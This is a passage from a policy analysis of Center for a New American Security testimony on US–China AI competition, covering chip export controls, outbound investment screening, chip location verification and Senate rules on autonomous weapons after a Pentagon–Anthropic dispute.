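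She saw only a limited role for export controls here. Once a developer publishes a model openly, anyone with an internet connection can get it, and export controls "cannot tell an AI company which values to have." Investment screening might do a little more. If a foreign investor could press an American start-up to ignore voluntary safety standards, for example, the government could block the deal or attach conditions. But screening would do nothing about an American-funded company that cuts corners to beat its competitors.

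In February 2024, Stokes said that any AI revolution in warfare was "still in its infancy, if it happens at all." A CNAS report from April 2025 said AI promises to transform warfare even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons did, because nuclear weapons mostly serve to deter, while AI can improve everything from logistics to autonomous weapons. But this range of uses doesn't show that AI will matter more, since a technology can change every part of an army and still matter less than a weapon that can destroy a city in minutes. Scharre's March 2026 essay on bureaucracy fits the slower pace that Stokes expected.

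### Limits on investment

In her April 2023 CNAS statement, Kilcrease focused mainly on investment. She compared export controls to a three-legged stool, with one set of rules for listed goods, one for listed buyers, and one for forbidden uses, such as military ones. These rules stop things from leaving the United States, but they don't stop an American from helping a Chinese company make the same things in China. The government could forbid a US firm to export an advanced chip while an American investor legally financed a Chinese factory to produce a comparable one. Kilcrease wanted to add investment controls as a "fourth leg."

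Kilcrease was less concerned about the money Americans invest in China than about the expertise that can come with it. China has plenty of capital. Foreigners invested $181 billion directly in China in 2021, according to figures in the CNAS statement, and less than $3 billion of that came from the United States. Cutting off under 2 percent of the total would have little effect. But some investors also bring experience in hiring engineers, running complex supply chains and keeping costs down, which export controls can't easily restrict. Kilcrease called such investment "smart money" and wanted to leave passive investment alone.

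Her plan would first require Americans to notify the government when they invested in Chinese firms making technology that US export controls would cover. Existing data were too poor to show which investments transferred expertise, so the government would use the notifications to find out. Meanwhile, it could ban investment in Chinese firms making military items and widen an existing sanctions program that restricted only trading in public securities. Later it would review individual deals, starting with semiconductors, and normally refuse those involving chips that an American company could not export to China. She wanted public consultation before any of this took effect.

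This is a careful design, but her evidence that American expertise makes a large difference is thin. She partly admits this by including the notification rule. Kilcrease also warned against covering too much investment, citing an estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that some proposals would cover 43 percent of US investment in China. Others opposed the whole idea, including Inu Manak of the Council on Foreign Relations in a 2022 paper, *Outbound Investment Screening Would Be a Mistake*.

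The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, can review any foreign takeover of an American business. But it could review a small Chinese stake in an AI start-up only in certain cases, for example if the start-up's technology was already under export control, and much new AI technology was not. In her CNAS statement, Kilcrease counted over $2 billion in funding rounds for US AI companies since 2018 that included Chinese investors, though she could not say how sensitive the companies were. She proposed a short additional list of technologies to be used only in investment reviews.

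She thought allies had to join the limits on investment in China. Otherwise, investors in Tokyo or London could quickly replace Americans, and American firms would lose business while China still got the expertise. Allies' screening of Chinese purchases also matters, because a buyer blocked from buying a company in California can look for a similar one in Europe.

Kilcrease returned to these questions at least three times in 2024. She addressed the Senate Banking Committee on January 18 in *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity* (Kilcrease, 2024). Twelve days later, in a House statement for CNAS (2024), she asked Congress to require that US investment rules align with those of key partners. In May, in a further statement for CNAS (2024), she asked it only to encourage alignment. The softer wording is more realistic, because Congress can't set the rules of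 partners such as Japan or the Netherlands. In both statements she also called for an independent evaluation of any new powers, which would help fill the gap in her evidence. Congress has since passed an outbound investment law.

### Whether chip controls work

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Stokes supported the controls but agreed that they were "leaky." In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission transcript, he cites as weaknesses a black and gray market in chips, access to computing power through cloud services, and China's improving factories. CNAS's 2025 report on smuggling gave a median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. Proposed remedies usually focus on better enforcement. The Chip Security Act, for example, would require location verification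 for exported chips, but it would not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power abroad.

Chip controls can still be useful when some chips are smuggled into China, because smuggled chips cost more, arrive in smaller numbers and come without the maker's support. The controls' effect depends on how much computing power China would have had without them, which no CNAS witness estimated.

Critics also say the controls push China to build its own chips. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, called them a failure in May 2025 for roughly this reason. The controls surely gave Chinese companies a larger protected market. But China was trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, and its desire to make them doesn't guarantee that it can. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000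 AI chips that year. China's ability to make chips depends partly on the limits on chipmaking equipment, which require cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands because those countries make much of the most advanced machinery. Stokes said that needing their cooperation had limited what the United States could do.

The limits on chip sales have cost American companies money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the government restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. But its total revenue rose 65 percent in the year to January 2026, to about $216 billion, so the lost sales have not left it short of money for research. Smaller companies that depend more on China may have a stronger complaint.

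Stokes advised constraining China's military AI "in a narrow way." Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked whether anyone can limit only the military uses of AI if it is as general as electricity. Stokes replied that this was very hard, if not impossible, especially in China. By "narrow" he meant controls that do not ruin the American companies on which US progress depends. The policy he defended therefore also limits China's civilian AI, and its supporters should weigh the diplomatic and economic downsides of that.

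### The H200 decision

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip far more powerful than the H20, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. The Commerce Department put the change into a rule in January 2026, and now reviews license applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule caps shipments to China at half of what the seller supplies to American customers, requires independent testing in the United States, and forbids military use. If Stokes was right that civilian and military AI are almost impossible to separate in China, the ban on military use will be very hard to enforce.

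Sales started slowly, partly because Chinese customs officials initially held up the chips. The Chinese government then let some companies buy them. Nvidia said in late February that it had not yet earned any revenue from the licenses, and in March that it had received orders and was restarting production.

The CNAS witnesses usually treated slowing China's chip industry and slowing its AI as one aim, but the decision separates them. Selling the H200 may help slow the chip industry by reducing demand for Huawei's chips. It also gives Chinese companies more computing power now, which works against slowing China's AI. Kilcrease's investment plan mainly serves the first aim, so the government could allow H200 sales and still forbid Americans to finance a Chinese competitor. But her rule of thumb, to refuse investment in chips that US firms cannot export, becomes harder to apply when US firms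 can export a chip only in some cases.

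## What became of the recommendations in Congress

Congress has acted on much of what CNAS witnesses discussed, but that does not show that it acted because of them. The best evidence of influence would be a bill or official report that cites a witness for the recommendation itself. Matching text is weaker evidence, and it counts for little unless the detail is unusual, because many people in Washington propose similar things in similar words. The fact that a law came after the testimony proves very little, because members often invite witnesses who support what they already plan to do. It also matters whether someone else proposed the idea first.

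### The AI commission of 2018

In the NDAA passed in 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body to advise on AI and national security. Scharre had testified twice that January. Representative Elise Stefanik chaired the first of those hearings, and in March she introduced a bill to set up the commission.

That order of events suggests that Scharre may have influenced Stefanik, but most of what Scharre recommended that month concerned bombers, procurement rules, science education and immigration. Two other witnesses testified with him on January 9, so even if Stefanik got the idea from the hearing, it may have come from one of them. She could also have got it from other countries' plans, without a think tank's help. China had published a national AI plan in 2017, and over a dozen other countries had strategies of their own, as CNAS's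 *Congress Can Help the United States Lead in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pointed out.

That article urged the new commission to set an ambitious agenda. It appeared in December 2018, months after Congress had created the commission, so it can't have contributed to that decision. CNAS had a clearer connection to the commission's later work, though it came through an appointment rather than testimony. The vice chair, Robert Work, had been CNAS's chief executive before he became deputy secretary of defense in 2014.

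### Investment in China

Kilcrease's April 2023 plan to the USCC for screening American investment in China more closely resembles what later became law. In December 2025 Congress put the FIGHT China Act, an outbound investment measure, into the NDAA for 2026. The Senate passed the NDAA by 77 votes to 20 and President Trump signed it the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025). Senator John Cornyn wrote the FIGHT China Act, and its stated purpose was to keep American capital from helping China's military, according to the committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025).

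Cornyn had introduced a screening bill with Senator Bob Casey in 2021, two years before Kilcrease's statement. Manak argued against the idea in 2022, and Kilcrease cited an estimate of how much investment the existing proposals would cover. The commission may have drawn on her statement for its 2023 report, but the idea was already before Congress.

Kilcrease may still have influenced the details. In August 2023, four months after the hearing, President Biden ordered the Treasury Department to set up an investment program. Since January 2025 the program has banned some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI and required notification of others, while exempting most purchases of publicly traded shares. Kilcrease had also wanted to exempt passive investors. But she wanted the government to learn from notifications before restricting investment in chips, and the Treasury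 banned some of that investment from the start. The new law matters mainly because a president can revoke an executive order but not a statute.

A year later, the USCC took up Kilcrease's other subject, Chinese investment in American start-ups. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the commission's 2024 annual report, recommended that Congress prohibit investors based in China from holding board seats or receiving inside information in strategic technology sectors. This went further than Kilcrease's proposal, a short list of technologies that would let the government review such deals one at a time.

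### A "Manhattan Project-like" program

In the same chapter, the commission made its best-known AI recommendation, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as people at every mental task. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would also give AI equipment a "DX rating," which puts an order ahead of a supplier's other work.

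The USCC names its February 2024 hearing, where Stokes testified, as a source for the chapter, along with expert consultations and its own research. Some of the findings resemble his testimony. One is that China can get computing power through cloud services outside the country, a weakness in the chip controls that Stokes had mentioned.

The commission's AGI recommendation has little in common with Stokes's advice. Stokes was talking about military AI, and he thought a revolution in warfare might never happen. Of his advice to Washington, only the call to improve American military AI overlaps with the commission's program. He also wanted talks with China and rules for military AI, but none of the chapter's recommendations concerns either. An endnote crediting Stokes with a fact about the PLA would not show that the commission followed his advice.

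The program might add to the "use or lose" pressure that Stokes described, because a publicly declared race would give China more reason to fear American AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had come much closer to the commission's idea in June 2024. His essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted a government AGI project and compared it to the Manhattan Project. He is a likelier source for the idea than Stokes, though this doesn't prove that the commissioners got it from him.

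### Chip smuggling and location verification

CNAS proposed location verification in a report, not at a hearing. The working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 11, 2025) put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of about 140,000. By these estimates, smuggled chips would account for between 1 and 40 percent of the computing power for training AI that China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent.

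The ranges are wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The CNAS researchers started from cases reported in the press, such as a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, and simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities from manufacturers and send some of the chips on to China.

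The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. The implied stock is near the median estimate, but this is weak confirmation because sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

To catch smugglers, CNAS wanted chip designers to add software that would let an owner prove a chip is not in China. The Commerce Department could then require regular proof as a condition of an export license. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away and can't be in China.

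A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up. But the method fails if someone extracts the key and installs it in a machine near the server. It also needs enough trusted servers close to where chips may legally be.

The Chip Security Act would put a version of this into law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, a month before the CNAS paper came out, so the paper can't have inspired it. An earlier CNAS report might have helped inspire it. In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building security features into AI chips. Outside CNAS, the national security advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the bill. Its *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that the bill would make export controls more effective.

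The bill is also less specific than CNAS was. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but a location signal is only one of about four options, which also include periodic inspections. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company can hide the evidence first. This is a good reason to prefer signals, which a server can request at any time.

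Nvidia's public objections have been about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors and kill switches in chips would give hackers a way in. That argument is stronger against a remote kill switch than against a feature that only confirms a chip's location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, made a different objection, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

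Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had answered the technical question with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the only evidence is Foster's account.

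The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Banks, reported that Senate leaders would add the bill to their version of the NDAA, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a "significant endorsement."

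The contents list of the Senate's draft NDAA, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), includes a yearly assessment of how much certain AI chips contribute to China's military capabilities. Stokes had asked for better intelligence on China's military AI, but others wanted it too. The assessment could supply some of the evidence that the debate over chip controls has lacked.

### The Anthropic dispute and the Senate's rules

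The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 provisions on autonomous weapons followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its relationship with Anthropic began to break down in late December, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon wanted to use the companies' models for "all lawful purposes," but Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might be critical to national defense but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them.

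On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in March, but an appeals court denied the company a stay in April, which undid the injunction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

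The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any similar model, in an autonomous weapon. The argument was about what it might do later, and Directive 3000.09 gave it wide discretion. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the directive requires "human judgment" but not a person's approval of each target. A commander can assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon, and let it operate on its own.

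Several Democratic senators responded with bills. Chris Coons defended Anthropic's two limits as "commonsense policies" on the day of Trump's order, in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). Mark Kelly later introduced a bill on human judgment in autonomous weapons, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026). Four days after that, in June, Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced their own bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

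The committee's text tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, so it is far from the ban that Human Rights Watch wants. It would turn the directive's review process into law and add these requirements:

- Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down.
- The system must keep records of how it selected its targets.
- The Pentagon's testing office must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.
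- The Pentagon must collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses in one place.
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also bar the military from using the technology to monitor, track or profile people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association found the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

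In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) argue that human oversight "is not a brake on adoption" but a foundation for it. That depends largely on testing, but the White House has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds. If the office loses most of its money while taking on a large new job, it will either delay weapons or approve them without examining them closely.

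Putting the rules into law matters because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Congress had only required the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days and file a yearly report on autonomous weapons. On June 5, Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI and to update the directive within 90 days. Kelly's amendment would effectively override that order, according to Small Wars Journal.

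The committee approved the bill 18 to 9, with Kelly voting against it despite his amendment. In the full Senate, a July 14 vote to take up the bill failed because it got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed to end debate. Supporters moved to take it up again on July 27, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The House draft had no comparable rules on human oversight, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. Even if the NDAA passes, as it almost always does, negotiators could drop the Senate's rules from the final text.

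CNAS has no documented role in these provisions. Coons and Reed's summary of their bill does not mention any think tank. Other groups campaigned openly for such rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the leaders of both armed services committees in June, asking that service members keep the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons. In October, the Center for American Progress published Allison McManus's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

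Scharre's testimony is an unlikely source of the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, because he said little in it about human control. Stokes suggested in 2024 that the United States and China agree to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions, which resembles the ban, but Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties had already sought such a ban in 2023.

The main principle in the Senate text, "appropriate levels of human judgment," comes from Directive 3000.09, which Scharre helped write. This is the closest match among these cases between a CNAS witness's work and proposed law, but Scharre worked on the directive as a Pentagon official, before he joined CNAS.

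The bill would also permit a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The command would be a more permanent version of the special organizations that Scharre criticized in 2018, and would not by itself make the Pentagon's ordinary system faster.

### Influence without a citation

A witness can influence a bill without being cited. An idea can reach the bill through a staff interview before the hearing and never appear in a transcript. Industry input can also go unrecorded. In his account of the Chip Security Act, Foster told a reporter about his talks with Nvidia, which the public would not otherwise know about.

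The experts' careers are easier to trace than their conversations. Stokes had worked on the USCC's staff, but the AGI recommendation did not include his advice. As vice chair of the AI commission, Work could help write its recommendations himself.

Ideas can also move from government to CNAS, as when Scharre brought the Pentagon's approach to autonomous weapons to the center.
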